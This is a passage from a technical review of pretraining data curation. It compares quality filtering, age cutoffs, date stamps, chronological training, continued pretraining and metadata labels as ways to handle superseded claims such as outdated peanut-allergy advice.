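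DCLM-Baseline's filters reduce a sample of 670 million tokens to about 14 million. Because that is very little to train on, Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text, and the unfiltered sample still gave better results.

They then added two kinds of junk to the sample: strings of invented words, each made of three to eight random letters, and extra web pages with their words in random order. Both kinds made small models worse. In the 330-million-parameter model, the shuffled pages improved the results after about 11 billion training tokens, except in the version with eight times as much shuffled text as normal text, which was still improving when training ended. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" close together, so a large enough model can learn something from it. The random strings contain no such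 information, and larger models mostly learned to ignore them.

The larger the sample, the more training it took for unfiltered text to give better results than filtered text. A model with one billion parameters needed about one epoch on 670 million tokens, three on 2 billion and ten on 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the full 240 trillion tokens in two ways, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and the other assuming four epochs. By both estimates, unfiltered text would become better at around 10^30 arithmetic operations. The largest training runs they cite used about 5 × 10^26, a two-thousandth of that, and they mention one forecast of runs reaching 10^29 by 2030.

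The estimate is a long extrapolation, since the full pool is 24,000 times larger than the biggest sample. It also compares unfiltered text only with RefinedWeb, so the crossing point for the stricter DCLM-Baseline could be different. The experiments themselves are more convincing, and show that large models can tolerate a lot of bad text and even benefit from it.

### When strict filtering pays

Developers with limited computing power can't train on all the available data, so they do better to choose the most useful part. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method called BETR (benchmark-targeted ranking), which scores web pages by their similarity to questions from standard tests and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The researchers trained more than 500 models to compare methods. With BETR, a model needed about a fifth of the computation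 to match the test scores of a model trained without the filter.

Filtering helped most on some tests of knowledge. Models trained on filtered data matched the unfiltered score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, with about a tenth of the computation, but needed more than half of the computation to do so on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. So a filter can concentrate useful knowledge, at least the knowledge that the tests cover.

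The best strictness depended on the computing budget. With 10^20 operations, it was best to keep only the top 3% of the text. The best share was about 10% at 10^22 operations, and the fitted curves put it at 30% beyond 10^23. The team summarised the trend as

F = 4 × 10^−5 × C^0.25,

where F is the percentage of tokens to keep and C is the number of operations. Taken literally, the formula reaches 100% at about 4 × 10^25 operations, far below the 10^30 that Mohri and colleagues estimated. But the team warns that the curve might bend before it gets there. When they kept the model the same size and trained it for longer, as developers often do, the best share also rose much more slowly.

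The two results also concern different raw material. The "unfiltered" text here came from corpora that had already had basic cleaning, one of them made with the RefinedWeb rules that Mohri and colleagues count as a filter. The results are therefore compatible, and both suggest that developers should filter less as their budgets grow.

The BETR experiments assumed an unlimited supply of text, which is unrealistic for large models. Keeping the top 10% of Nemotron-CC, one of the two corpora in the study, leaves only 630 billion tokens. Commercial models often use more than 15 trillion, so a developer would have to repeat the filtered text about 24 times to match that. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025), found that at small computing budgets, repeating strictly filtered text can work better than using the same amount of loosely filtered text. Mohri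 and colleagues point out that the effect at large budgets remained speculative in that work.

Strict filtering carries risks beyond the loss of data. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), Leo Gao reported that aggressive filtering could make a model worse on many tasks. Gao suspected that a filter's score only roughly measures what the developer wants, so optimizing for it too hard selects the wrong data. The BETR results illustrate the problem, since the version of the method aimed at ten common tests scored best on those tests but fell behind an ordinary quality filter on 39 others.

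### What these results say about superseded claims

Neither set of experiments tested whether models give current answers. A low loss doesn't show that they do, because the text used to measure loss can contain superseded claims. C4 comes from a crawl in April 2019, two years after the American peanut guidelines changed, and presumably includes many pages with the old advice. The BETR tests have answer keys, but most of their questions are about things that don't change, such as school science.

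Mohri and colleagues say their findings may not hold for false text that looks like good text. They expect that a model trained on enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" would learn the wrong capital. A superseded guideline is text of this kind. It is fluent and well organised, often comes from a respected source, and differs from the current guideline mainly in its conclusion.

The paper's theoretical explanation of its results depends on the same distinction. The paper proves, for a simple linear model, that a large enough model can learn several tasks without interference, so bad data for one task doesn't harm the others. But the proof assumes that the inputs for different tasks have nothing in common, which lets the model tell them apart. Random strings and ordinary English nearly satisfy this assumption, but old and new peanut advice don't, because both answer the same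 question in almost the same words.

A second calculation in the paper covers the case in which training examples disagree about an answer. It assumes that a large, well-trained model answers a question in proportion to the answers in similar training examples, which is frequency matching again. Let *p* be the share of those examples that give the correct answer. If the filter keeps a share *t* of the correct examples and a share *f* of the wrong ones, the model's loss on the question falls by

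−log[*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*/*t*].

The filter therefore helps whenever *f* is smaller than *t*. Suppose 10% of the pages about peanuts give the new advice, and a filter keeps 95% of those pages and 10% of the old ones. The loss falls by 1.64, and the probability of the new advice rises from 10% to 51%. The formula doesn't include the size of the model or the amount of computation. If the assumption holds, increasing either won't remove the need for a good filter for superseded claims, though it may remove the need for a general quality filter. A filter that mistakes most corrections for assertions of the old claim can do harm, because *t* can then fall below *f*.

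Mohri and colleagues checked how often Common Crawl contains false answers. They searched it for pages about questions from four subjects in MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer.

| Subject | Supporting pages (average) | Contradicting pages (average) |
|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 |
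| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 |

Supporting pages outnumbered contradicting ones by at least twelve to one in every subject, so a filter has little to correct for ordinary textbook facts. But the ratio may be reversed for superseded claims, and a sample of textbook questions would contain few of those. The team calls the check very brief and says that models trained on unfiltered text probably do learn some inaccuracies. Anyone with the same tools could repeat the check on medical questions whose answers have changed.

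### What an age cutoff would remove

The crudest way to remove superseded claims is to drop everything written before a certain year. To estimate how much data this would remove, a developer needs to know when the text in a corpus was written. Crawl dates don't help with C4 because all of it comes from one crawl in April 2019, so a cutoff based on them would keep either everything or nothing.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, estimated the age of C4's pages by checking when the Internet Archive first recorded each of a million randomly chosen web addresses from the dataset. By this measure, 92% of the pages dated from 2011 to 2019, and most of the rest were 10 to 20 years old at the time of the crawl. Dropping everything from before 2011 would therefore remove about 8% of C4's pages, or about 12 billion of its 156 billion tokens if old pages are as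 long as new ones.

This estimate is rough because the archive had recorded only about 65% of C4's addresses, and it sometimes reached a page months after its creation, which makes the page look too new. Pages can also look too old. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), which uses the same method on several corpora, notes that the archive's first date may belong to an earlier version of the page than the one in the corpus. For example, a 2011 cutoff would remove the current version of a medical site's peanut page if the site first published the page in 2005 and rewrote it in 2018.

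A 2011 cutoff would also be too early for the peanut advice, since the recommendation to start early came in 2017. Dodge and colleagues don't give a figure for a 2017 cutoff, but it would remove about three quarters of C4 if the 92% were spread evenly over the period. The real share is probably lower, because web collections tend to contain more recent pages than old ones. *What's In My Big Data?* reports that two other corpora consisted mostly of documents from the previous five years.

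Going by Chai and Xiong's measurements, repeating the remaining text four times could make up for much of the lost volume, even in the worst case. The cutoff is a bad rule mainly because of which text it removes. Old documents explain methods that are still in use, describe events that nobody has written about since, and show how people argued and wrote at the time. Scientific collections would lose the most, since some of their papers predate the internet. A cutoff would also delete Marshall and Warren's early papers on stomach ulcers but keep newer articles that repeat the old advice.

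Some evidence suggests that old scientific papers, in their original form, contribute less than one might expect. In *Data Darwinism*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) first trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on a corpus without scientific text, then added scientific books and papers. The raw text barely improved scores on standard tests or on questions based on similar literature. Scores rose only after a language model cleaned up the documents and spelled out their reasoning. But the team didn't compare old papers with new ones, so a curator can't use the result to justify dropping the old ones in particular. Test scores also don't show whether a model can explain what doctors believed in 1990.

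The best argument for a cutoff is Thomas and colleagues' finding that small models trained only on recent text usually predicted the next year's text better. They suggest sampling old documents less often, which would probably keep much of that benefit without discarding the documents.

### What targeted removal would cost

Filtering out only documents with known errors removes far less data. Gracia estimated that the scientific corpus peS2o contains about 12,200 retracted papers. *What's In My Big Data?* reports that the median peS2o document has 4,582 tokens, and its other figures imply a total of about 40 billion tokens. At that median length, the retracted papers would total about 56 million tokens, or 0.14% of the corpus. The table compares this with other rules, counting one page for each error that Gracia found on the web.

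| Rule | Corpus | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Drop text that fails DCLM-Baseline's filters | Sample of Common Crawl | 97.9% of tokens |
| Drop pages first archived before 2011 | C4 | About 8% |
| Drop retracted papers | peS2o | About 0.14% of tokens |
| Drop a page for each error in internet standards | Sample of English FineWeb | 0.00004% of pages (60) |
| Drop a page for each error in EU law | French and Italian FineWeb-2 | 0.00002% of pages (124) |

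The last two figures are minimums, because Gracia stopped looking for copies of an EU-law error after confirming one, and the search can't have found every error. But even if there were a thousand times as many pages, removing them would shrink either corpus by less than 0.05%. Overturned scientific claims are probably far more common than these errors, and nobody has counted how many documents contain them.

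For those claims, most of the lost volume would come from a classifier's mistakes. The hypothetical classifier described earlier, which wrongly flags 5% of good documents, would remove nearly 6% of a corpus to get rid of superseded claims in less than 1% of it. In a corpus of 32 trillion tokens, that is almost 2 trillion. A developer could easily replace the lost volume by loosening the quality threshold. DCLM-Baseline's filters, for example, would only have to keep 2.2% of Common Crawl instead of 2.1%. But the extra pages would be about all sorts of subjects, and would replace few of the corrections and histories that the classifier had removed by mistake. To get those back, the developer would have to check the flagged documents on each subject and restore the ones that state the current advice.

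## Date stamps and training in time order

Developers can also keep all the text and change how they present it to the model. They can add a date stamp to each document, which lets the model associate each claim with a year, or train on the documents in time order, so that the newest come last. Both methods require at least a rough idea of each document's age.

### What a year adds to the prediction

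Ordinary pretraining teaches a model to predict an answer *v* from a question *i* alone (P(*v* | *i*)). With a date stamp, the model can also use the year *y* and learn P(*v* | *i*, *y*).

The year helps only to the extent that answers change with it. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, measure the benefit as the difference between the lowest loss a model could reach without the year and the lowest it could reach with it:

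R = H(V | I) − H(V | I, Y) = MI(V; Y | I).

H is entropy, the average uncertainty about the answer, and MI is the conditional mutual information between the answer and the year. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

The table uses the invented corpus of 900 pages with the old peanut advice and 100 with the new, and assumes that every page dates from either 2005 or 2020. It shows two ways the pages could be divided between those years, and a third case in which every page carries only its crawl date.

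| Dates on the pages | Uncertainty without the year (bits) | Uncertainty with the year (bits) | Gain (bits) | Probability of new advice for the latest year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005: 900 old; 2020: 100 new | 0.469 | 0 | 0.469 | 100% |
| 2005: 800 old; 2020: 100 old and 100 new | 0.469 | 0.2 | 0.269 | 50% |
| 2023 on all 1,000 pages | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 | 10% |

In the first case, the old advice still outnumbers the new by nine to one, but a model that uses the dates would always give the new advice for 2020. The developer would not have to delete or reweight anything, or even know that the advice had changed.

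A date stamp separates the years, but within each year the model still matches how often each claim appears. If most pages written in 2020 repeat the old advice, the model will learn that this is what people say in 2020. Something similar happened with vitamin E, where half of the citing articles were still favourable five years after the HOPE trial.

A date doesn't show which scientific claim is right. A model trained with dates learns what people wrote about peanuts in 2005, which helps it read an old medical record, but it has to learn from other text that the later advice is better supported.

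### The first time-aware models

The idea of putting the year in front of the text goes back to *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* by Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021). They took pretrained T5 models, a family of Google models that fill in missing words, and trained them further on news articles from 2010 to 2018. They trained one version on the articles without dates and another on the same articles with a prefix such as "year: 2014". A third approach used nine separate models, one for each year.

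The team tested the models on fill-in-the-blank sentences whose correct answer depends on the year, such as "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___". They scored the answers by F1, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale of 0 to 100. For 2010 to 2018, the version without dates scored 28.1, the nine yearly models 28.5 and the version with the prefix 29.6.

The prefix gave a small improvement that depended on model size. It made no difference at 110 million parameters, but at 11 billion it raised the average score over all test years from 28.4 to 30.5.

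When asked who chaired the Federal Reserve in 2019, the model trained without date prefixes named Janet Yellen, while the model trained with them correctly named Jerome Powell. The model without dates also named Theresa May as head of the British government in 2011, five years before she took office. It tended to give whichever answer was most prominent across the whole period, so training without dates does not always favour the older answer.

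Dates helped more when the team updated the models with articles from 2019. The model without dates learned the new facts but got worse on the earlier years. The model with dates barely got worse as long as at least 40% of the text used for the update came from those years. With an even mix of old and new text, it needed 10,000 further steps to match a model retrained for 300,000 steps. The date prefix apparently let the model store the new answer alongside the old one instead of overwriting it. With superseded claims, this would preserve a subject's history but also keep the old claim in the model.

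Dhingra and colleagues point out that an article's publication date may not be the date of the events it describes. Only 3.9% of the sentences in their news corpus mentioned a year between 2010 and 2018, so the model had to take most of its dates from the prefix. The prefix could mislead the model when a document corrects an earlier claim. For example, the 2017 peanut guidelines restate the advice of 2000, so a prefix of "2017" would apply to both the old advice and the new. Wang, Jatowt and Cai (2024) trained BiTimeBERT 2.0 on both publication dates and the dates mentioned in the text, but they also used news articles.

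### Questions without a date

Most people who ask about peanuts will not mention a year. If every training document began with a date, a question without one would be unlike anything in the training data, and the model would not have learned to answer it with current knowledge. The survey *It's High Time* reports that most models built to handle time still have trouble with vague or implicit time references.

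The simplest remedy is for the chat program to add today's date to every question. *TiMoE* (2025) describes a more elaborate design that takes the date as a separate input and ignores the parts of the model trained on text from after that date. It scored about 3% higher than leading models of similar size on questions about changing facts and gave fewer outdated answers. Both approaches rely on the model having learned to connect dates with answers.

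Models also have to answer questions asked after their training text ends. A corpus that ends in 2025 contains nothing dated 2026, so the model has to extrapolate. In the T5 experiments, the date prefix helped somewhat. On sentences about 2019 and 2020, after the training articles ended, the model with dates scored 22.2 and the one without scored 19.8. The model with dates was only better at carrying forward facts that had stayed the same, and did not predict any changes. A model should also carry forward medical advice until it is trained on something newer.

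Another remedy is to leave the date off some training documents, so that the model also learns to answer without one. But if those documents come from every period, the model will match how often each claim appears in them and again favor the old advice. The undated documents have to be recent, or the model has to be trained on the recent ones last.

### Training in time order

Pretraining normally shuffles the documents, so a page from 2005 may follow one from 2020. Zhao and Zhu tested training on them in chronological order instead. They generated records for 25,000 invented people (more for the larger models), each of whom appears 1,000 times between 2000 and 2024. Each record gives the person's birthday, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city. The birthday and birth city never change, while the employer changes about ten times.

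They built six corpora from these records. In three, each person's records ran from oldest to newest, and in the other three all the records were shuffled. Within each group, one corpus had a year on every record, one had a year on half of them, and one had no years. They trained models of 110, 350 and 682 million parameters from scratch on each corpus.

The models trained in time order were most accurate on the latest facts and did poorly on earlier years, even when every record included its year. As training moved through the records, accuracy on 2005 rose and then fell, then accuracy on 2010 did the same, and so on. This pattern repeated in every epoch. Models trained on shuffled records that included years did well on all periods. Zhao and Zhu call these models generalists and the ones trained in time order specialists.

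The difference follows from the formula for what a year adds. In a time-ordered corpus, two consecutive records of the same person gave the same value about 99% of the time, compared with about 20% after shuffling. The year therefore added almost no information about the value within the stretch of text a model was currently learning from. Zhao and Zhu put the gain from the year at no more than 0.01 bits per record in time order and at 0.69 bits after shuffling. In the peanut example, a model that read all the 2005 pages and then all the 2020 pages could do well throughout by repeating the answer it had just seen.

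So date stamps and time order partly work against each other. A model trained on shuffled data has to use the dates, which it needs for questions about the past. Training in time order gives the model the latest answer without any dates, but the model loses the earlier ones.

### Why later updates need fewer steps

Zhao and Zhu then taught the finished models new facts, such as a new employer for a known person. They trained each model on one sentence until it gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Models trained in time order needed 27 to 58% fewer steps than those trained on shuffled records, whether the update changed a known fact or added a new person. The reduction was generally greater in larger models. When the corpus contained no years, models with 682 million parameters needed a median of 49 steps to change a fact after training in time order and 118 after shuffled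 training.

They predict the number of steps with the formula

N = D / (ηA‖g₀‖₁).

D is the gap between the log-probabilities of the old and new answers before the update, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. ‖g₀‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the initial gradient, so it measures how strongly the new answer's probability responds to small changes in the parameters. A is a constant fitted once for all the models. The update is quick if the gap is small or the response is strong.

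Of the smallest models without years, the one trained in time order started with a gap 1.27 times as large as the shuffled model's, but its gradient was 2.82 times as large, so the formula predicts that it would need about 45% as many steps. It needed 58%, partly because updates to the shuffled model sped up more as they went on. Across all the models, the predicted and observed numbers had a correlation of 0.91.

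This gives developers who expect to correct a model often a reason to train in time order. But the advantage applies to any new answer, right or wrong, so a model that quickly learns a revised guideline would presumably learn an old one just as quickly from a batch of outdated pages.

### A mixed design that keeps the history

Zhao and Zhu divided the records at 2021. They shuffled the earlier records and kept the year on each, so that the model would learn which answer belonged to which year. They left each person's later records in time order and removed the year from half of those records, so that the model would connect an undated question with the latest answer. For comparison, they trained a second model on the same records, all shuffled.

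Only the model with the mixed design did well both on dated questions about the past and on undated questions about the present. It also needed 16 to 44% fewer steps to update than the shuffled version, and the updates damaged 5 to 57% fewer facts about other people.

The same design worked on invented software documentation, with 25 numbered versions of each tool in place of years. When a question didn't name a version, the model trained with the mixed design gave the latest answer 98% of the time, compared with 26% for the shuffled model. Both answered almost perfectly when the question named an older version. This test is perhaps the closest of these to a superseded standard, because a later version explicitly replaces an earlier one.

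A developer can also apply the design to a finished model. Zhao and Zhu started from a 110-million-parameter model that had read shuffled records, half of them with years. It gave the latest value for 25% of undated questions. They trained it further on records it had already seen, presenting the recent ones undated in time order and the older ones dated and shuffled. Its score on undated questions rose to 93%, and it still got 98% of dated questions right. The gain came from the order, since training on the same records fully shuffled left the score at 22%.

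They repeated this with Gemma 2 9B, a Google chat model, and 5,324 real facts that had changed over time, such as the head coach of a football club. Accuracy rose from 42% to 98% on undated questions and from 40% to 99% on questions about past years. The training text was mostly questions and answers about these facts, so the scores probably reflect memorisation more than a general preference for recent knowledge.

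The model also lost about a quarter of its correct answers about past years on similar facts that the training text didn't cover. Its accuracy on facts from other sources and its general test scores held up. Nobody could list every changing fact on the web, so a developer using this method should expect the model to lose some knowledge of past years.

Every invented record in these experiments has the right date and gives the right value for that date. Real corpora are less reliable, since many articles from 2023 repeat old medical advice. If half of the newest pages gave the old peanut advice, training on them last would help a model no more than using their dates.

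### Time order on real web pages

In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Pilchen, Fabre and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6 billion parameters on Common Crawl's collections in order of crawl date, and compared them with models trained on shuffled text. They tested the models on more than 7,000 questions about facts that had changed over time.

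The models trained in time order did about as well as the shuffled models on general language tasks and common knowledge, and their factual knowledge was more recent and more precisely dated. The shuffled models favoured older data, which Pilchen and colleagues think may be because older facts are repeated more often. This is the most direct evidence that training order can counteract repetition in pretraining. Crawl dates worked well enough for ordering the data, even though every crawl contains old pages. But the questions were about facts that change as the world changes, and the effect may be weaker for medical advice, which stays online unchanged for longer than most news.

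Training a model strictly in time order can make it worse on older material, as Zhao and Zhu observed. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), a survey of search systems, describes similar results from ChronosLex, which adapted to new trends but got worse on older precedents when trained this way. Mixing a varied sample of older examples into the newer text gave the best results.

### Continued pretraining on newer pages

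Most developers don't retrain from scratch when they want a more current model. They can continue pretraining a finished model on newer text, which is a one-step version of training in time order. Öncel and colleagues did this with six open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, using educational web pages crawled after each model's knowledge cutoff.

The models answered true-or-false and multiple-choice questions drawn from daily news. On questions about events after the cutoff, five of the six models improved. The largest gain in F1, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.09 for OLMo 2 7B, and the average gain was 0.043. Retraining two of the models changed their scores by at most 0.015, so the largest gains are well beyond chance variation. Models originally trained on fewer tokens mostly gained more.

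Five of the six models also improved on questions from before the cutoff, and the average gain across all six was 0.027. General ability hardly changed, with average scores on 13 tests within 0.01 of the original models' scores.

Many answers changed in both directions, which the averages don't show. On true-or-false questions about events after the cutoff, OLMo 2 7B corrected its answer to 25.3% of the questions but switched from right to wrong on 13.1%. Across all the team's training runs, a model lost roughly 0.6 correct answers for each additional one it gained. Some of these switches are probably due to chance, since random guessing gets half of such questions right. Even so, a developer who checks only the average could miss that an update had made a correct medical answer wrong.

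Training on 6 billion tokens of pages with high scores for educational value worked nearly as well as training on 40 billion tokens chosen with a looser threshold. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 1B did equally well with either set, and OLMo 2 1B scored 0.49 with the smaller set and 0.51 with the larger. Repeating the smaller set seven times did not help Gemma. In the two models the team checked, performance levelled off within the first third of training, so short and frequent updates may be practical.

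All of this concerns news, and an overturned claim is harder to update. Little older text conflicts with a 2025 election result, whereas the new peanut advice has to replace a different answer that appeared many times in the model's earlier training data. Öncel and colleagues attribute the lack of net forgetting mainly to pages that Common Crawl collected more than once, which reinforce what the model had already learned. An unchanged 2003 article about infant feeding would reinforce the old advice in the same way. The educational score, like other quality filters, would not exclude it.

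The test also counts every lost old answer as damage. That is right for news questions, whose answers stay true, but a curator would want the model to stop giving parents the old peanut advice. A suitable test would reward that change and penalize a model that could no longer say what doctors used to recommend.

### Old answers that survive beneath new ones

An older experiment shows that a model can store answers from several years at once. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) collected 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2 had a knowledge cutoff of September 2022, but its answers best matched those for 2019. The largest version, with 70 billion parameters, had an F1 score of only 17.2 out of 100 against the 2022 answers, compared with 55.9 when an answer from any year counted.

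The team then trained the model on 5,000 other undated questions with their 2022 answers, choosing ones that it already had some chance of getting right. The score for 2022 rose to 27.9, while the score for an answer from any year stayed almost the same, at 55.4. The training had therefore added little knowledge and had mostly changed which of several remembered answers the model gave. Adding "as of year 2022" to the question, along with a few examples, worked nearly as well, scoring 27.4.

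This suggests that if a model has learned the current answers but still gives outdated ones, a developer could train it on just a few thousand questions with current answers. The preference for current answers might then spread to other subjects. It did spread to similar facts, since the test questions came from different Wikipedia pages than the training questions. Nobody has shown that it would spread, for example, from football coaches to medical advice.

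The same method can also bring old answers back. Training Llama 2 on answers for 2010 raised its score for that year to 2.8 times the original. In a smaller test, even training on Natural Questions, a widely used collection of questions with answers from several years earlier, shifted the model's answers towards 2017. Developers who update a corpus should therefore also check the age of the questions and answers they train on afterwards, since a few thousand old ones might undo some of the update.

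Direct edits can also leave the old answer in place. When Zhao and Zhu changed one fact about an invented person in the model with the mixed design, three of the four editing methods altered about 15% of that person's earlier history. The fourth, ROME, altered 82%. A developer who wants to preserve what doctors once advised would choose one of the first three, but the model could then still give the old advice in response to a suitably worded question.

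A model may also keep some record of when it learned something. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on six sets of facts in sequence. The facts were about famous people, whose names the researchers had replaced with random aliases. A simple classifier could use the model's internal activations to tell whether an alias came from the first or the last set with over 90% accuracy, even for aliases the classifier had not seen before. In a version with two sets, the model itself learned to report which set an alias came from, with about 80% accuracy.

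The signal mostly reflected when the model was last trained on each set. When the team trained the model again on an earlier set, that set came to look like the most recent one. After 30 further epochs on all six sets mixed together, the classifier was still right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

If a developer trained in time order, a model could in principle use this signal to prefer what it learned last. But the signal reflects the order of training rather than the age of the claim, so an old article that appeared again in the newest crawl would make the old peanut advice look recent. The six sets also never contradicted each other, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave conflicting facts to future work. So it isn't known whether a model uses the signal to choose between two answers, or whether it could without extra training.

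*ScienceMeter* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test on scientific knowledge. It took claims from 15,444 papers in ten fields and grouped the papers into those from before a model's cutoff, newer papers that cite them, and still newer ones that stood in for future research. It updated two models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 32B, with the abstracts of the newer papers. The best methods preserved 85.9% of the earlier claims the model had known, taught it 71.7% of the new claims it had not known, and let it correctly predict 37.7% of the future ones. These figures average the best result for each model and task in computer science, and no single method achieved all three.

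Continued pretraining on the abstracts did much worse at teaching new claims. When asked whether a named paper supported a claim, Llama learned 37.3% of the unfamiliar claims and became confidently wrong about another 29.9%. OLMo 2 learned 18.7% and became confidently wrong about 40.7%. Putting the abstract in OLMo 2's prompt instead raised the share it got right to 57.7% and cut the confident errors to 3.3%. The training covered each abstract only once and adjusted only a small set of added parameters, so a longer run might have done better. Still, training on a single new paper is evidently a weak way to update a model on a subject.

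*ScienceMeter* does not test overturned claims, because its aim is to add new findings without disturbing what a model has learned about earlier papers. Its questions also name the paper, so a model would score well for recalling what the American Academy of Pediatrics advised in its 2000 statement. A model should be able to recall that, but the test would not show whether the model gives the same advice to a parent who asks today.

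## Labelling, correcting and rewriting superseded text

A date stamp records when a document was written, but the model still has to infer whether the advice in it holds. A developer can supply that information directly by labelling the document, correcting the outdated sentence, or rewriting the document to give the current advice. The table applies each treatment to an invented sentence from a 2003 parenting article.

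| Treatment | Text in the corpus |
|---|---|
| None | Do not give peanuts to a baby at high risk of allergy before the age of three. |
| Labelled | [Outdated advice, replaced by US guidelines in 2017.] Do not give peanuts to a baby at high risk of allergy before the age of three. |
| Locally corrected | Doctors used to say that a baby at high risk of allergy should not have peanuts before the age of three, but since 2017 US guidelines have recommended them from as early as four to six months for babies with severe eczema or egg allergy. |
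| Rewritten | If your baby has severe eczema or an egg allergy, ask a doctor about allergy testing, and introduce peanut-containing food as early as four to six months. |

The labelled version keeps every word of the old sentence, so the model still trains on it. The corrected version mentions the old advice only as something doctors used to say, and the rewritten version omits it. Whoever writes the corrected or rewritten version also has to decide whether "high risk" referred to the same babies in 2003 as in 2017.

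### Source labels in pretraining

The easiest label to add is a page's web address, because most web corpora already store it. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) introduced a method called MeCo, for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". For the first 90% of pretraining, they put the name of the website before each page's text and trained the model to predict the text but not the label. For the last 10%, they left the labels out so that the model would also work without them.

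A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten standard tests, while an ordinary model trained on the same text averaged 55.7. The ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so MeCo needed a third less data. MeCo also helped at sizes from 600 million to 8 billion parameters and with two other corpora, although the team had the resources for only one run of each experiment.

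The final phase without labels was essential. A model that saw labels throughout pretraining scored only 28.8 on a set of difficult school science questions when it had to answer without a label, while the ordinary model scored 42.7. Training with labels for superseded text would need a similar final phase. The text in that phase should be current, as should the undated text in a corpus with date stamps.

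A label in the prompt can also steer the trained model. On a test of common sense, the MeCo model scored 60.9% when the question followed a trivia site's address and 53.6% when it followed the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Invented addresses also worked. After further tests with scrambled addresses and topic labels, Gao and colleagues concluded that labels help mainly by grouping documents that belong together. This is a drawback for superseded claims, because the American Academy of Pediatrics published both the 2000 statement and its replacements, and a source label would group them together.

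Follow-up studies found more mixed results on which labels help. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. A model given full web addresses matched the ordinary model's final score after 60 billion tokens, but the benefit appeared only when each test question came with five worked examples. Without examples, the two models averaged 46.9 and 46.7. Rounded quality scores and broad categories of topic and format didn't speed up training. The team also failed to reproduce the gain from MeCo, possibly because they used different data and a different testing program.

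That study used quality scores with only three levels. In a second study with the same kind of model, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, kept the first decimal place of each score, and the finer scores sped up training about as much as web addresses did. Detailed topic labels written by a language model also helped, though less. Combining addresses with finer scores gave no additional gain by the end of training.

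These studies measured how quickly a model gains general ability, and none tested whether a label can separate two contradictory claims. Their results therefore need not count against a two-value label, "current" or "outdated", even though it is coarser than three levels of quality. Such a label could be ideal for separating contradictory claims. In the invented corpus of 900 old peanut pages and 100 new ones, an accurate label would remove all uncertainty about which advice comes next.

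The position of the label may also matter. When Fan and colleagues put the coarse quality score after the text and trained the model to predict it, the model needed 80 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. A developer could similarly put "outdated advice" at the end of a document. The model would then have to learn to recognise outdated advice from the text itself, which might be more useful than a warning at the start.

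### A token that marks useful text

Source labels became popular partly because of an experiment with invented biographies. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained small models from scratch and estimated how many bits of knowledge they stored per parameter. Fully trained models, which had around 1,000 exposures to each fact, stored about 2 bits per parameter. With only 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit.

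They then mixed the useful biographies with junk, so that seven eighths of the training tokens described other people, most of whom appeared only once. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, but the model's capacity for useful knowledge fell by as much as a factor of 20. With longer training, the drop shrank to a factor of 3 when each useful fact appeared 300 times, and to 1.3 at 1,000 times.

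Adding one special token to the start of every useful biography cut the reduction in stored knowledge from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. After encountering each biography 300 times, the model stored as much as one trained without junk did after 100. The model learned to treat documents with the token differently through training alone, because they were worth memorising and the others weren't. Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that website names could serve the same purpose in a real corpus.

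However, the junk in this experiment described different people from the useful facts, so it competed with them for space in the model but never contradicted them. Old peanut advice takes up very little space because it is one claim repeated many times, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that junk made of endlessly repeated facts did not harm the useful ones. The old advice causes trouble because it answers the same question as the new advice. The experiment therefore supports labelling good sources in general, but it provides little evidence about how a label would affect a conflict between two statements from good sources.

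### Learned trust in sources

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* by Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) examines a conflict of this kind. The researchers replaced the names of famous people with random aliases. They then fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on definitions, which stated whom an alias stood for, and on question-answer pairs, which gave facts about the person behind the alias. Each definition began with one of two random six-character tags. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the question-answer pairs, and those with the second never did.

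In the next stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases, without any questions or answers about them. It then answered more questions correctly about the people whose definitions carried the reliable tag, which showed that earlier training had taught it to learn more from definitions with that tag. The difference was small but consistent across 20 runs. It first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size, but shrank with larger batches (more examples per training step).

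If this carries over to pretraining, a label could work without anyone defining it. If a developer put the same "outdated" tag on thousands of documents that other text in the corpus contradicts, the model might come to learn less from anything with that tag, including claims the corpus never corrects. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only toy data, and the tag in their main experiment was always accurate.

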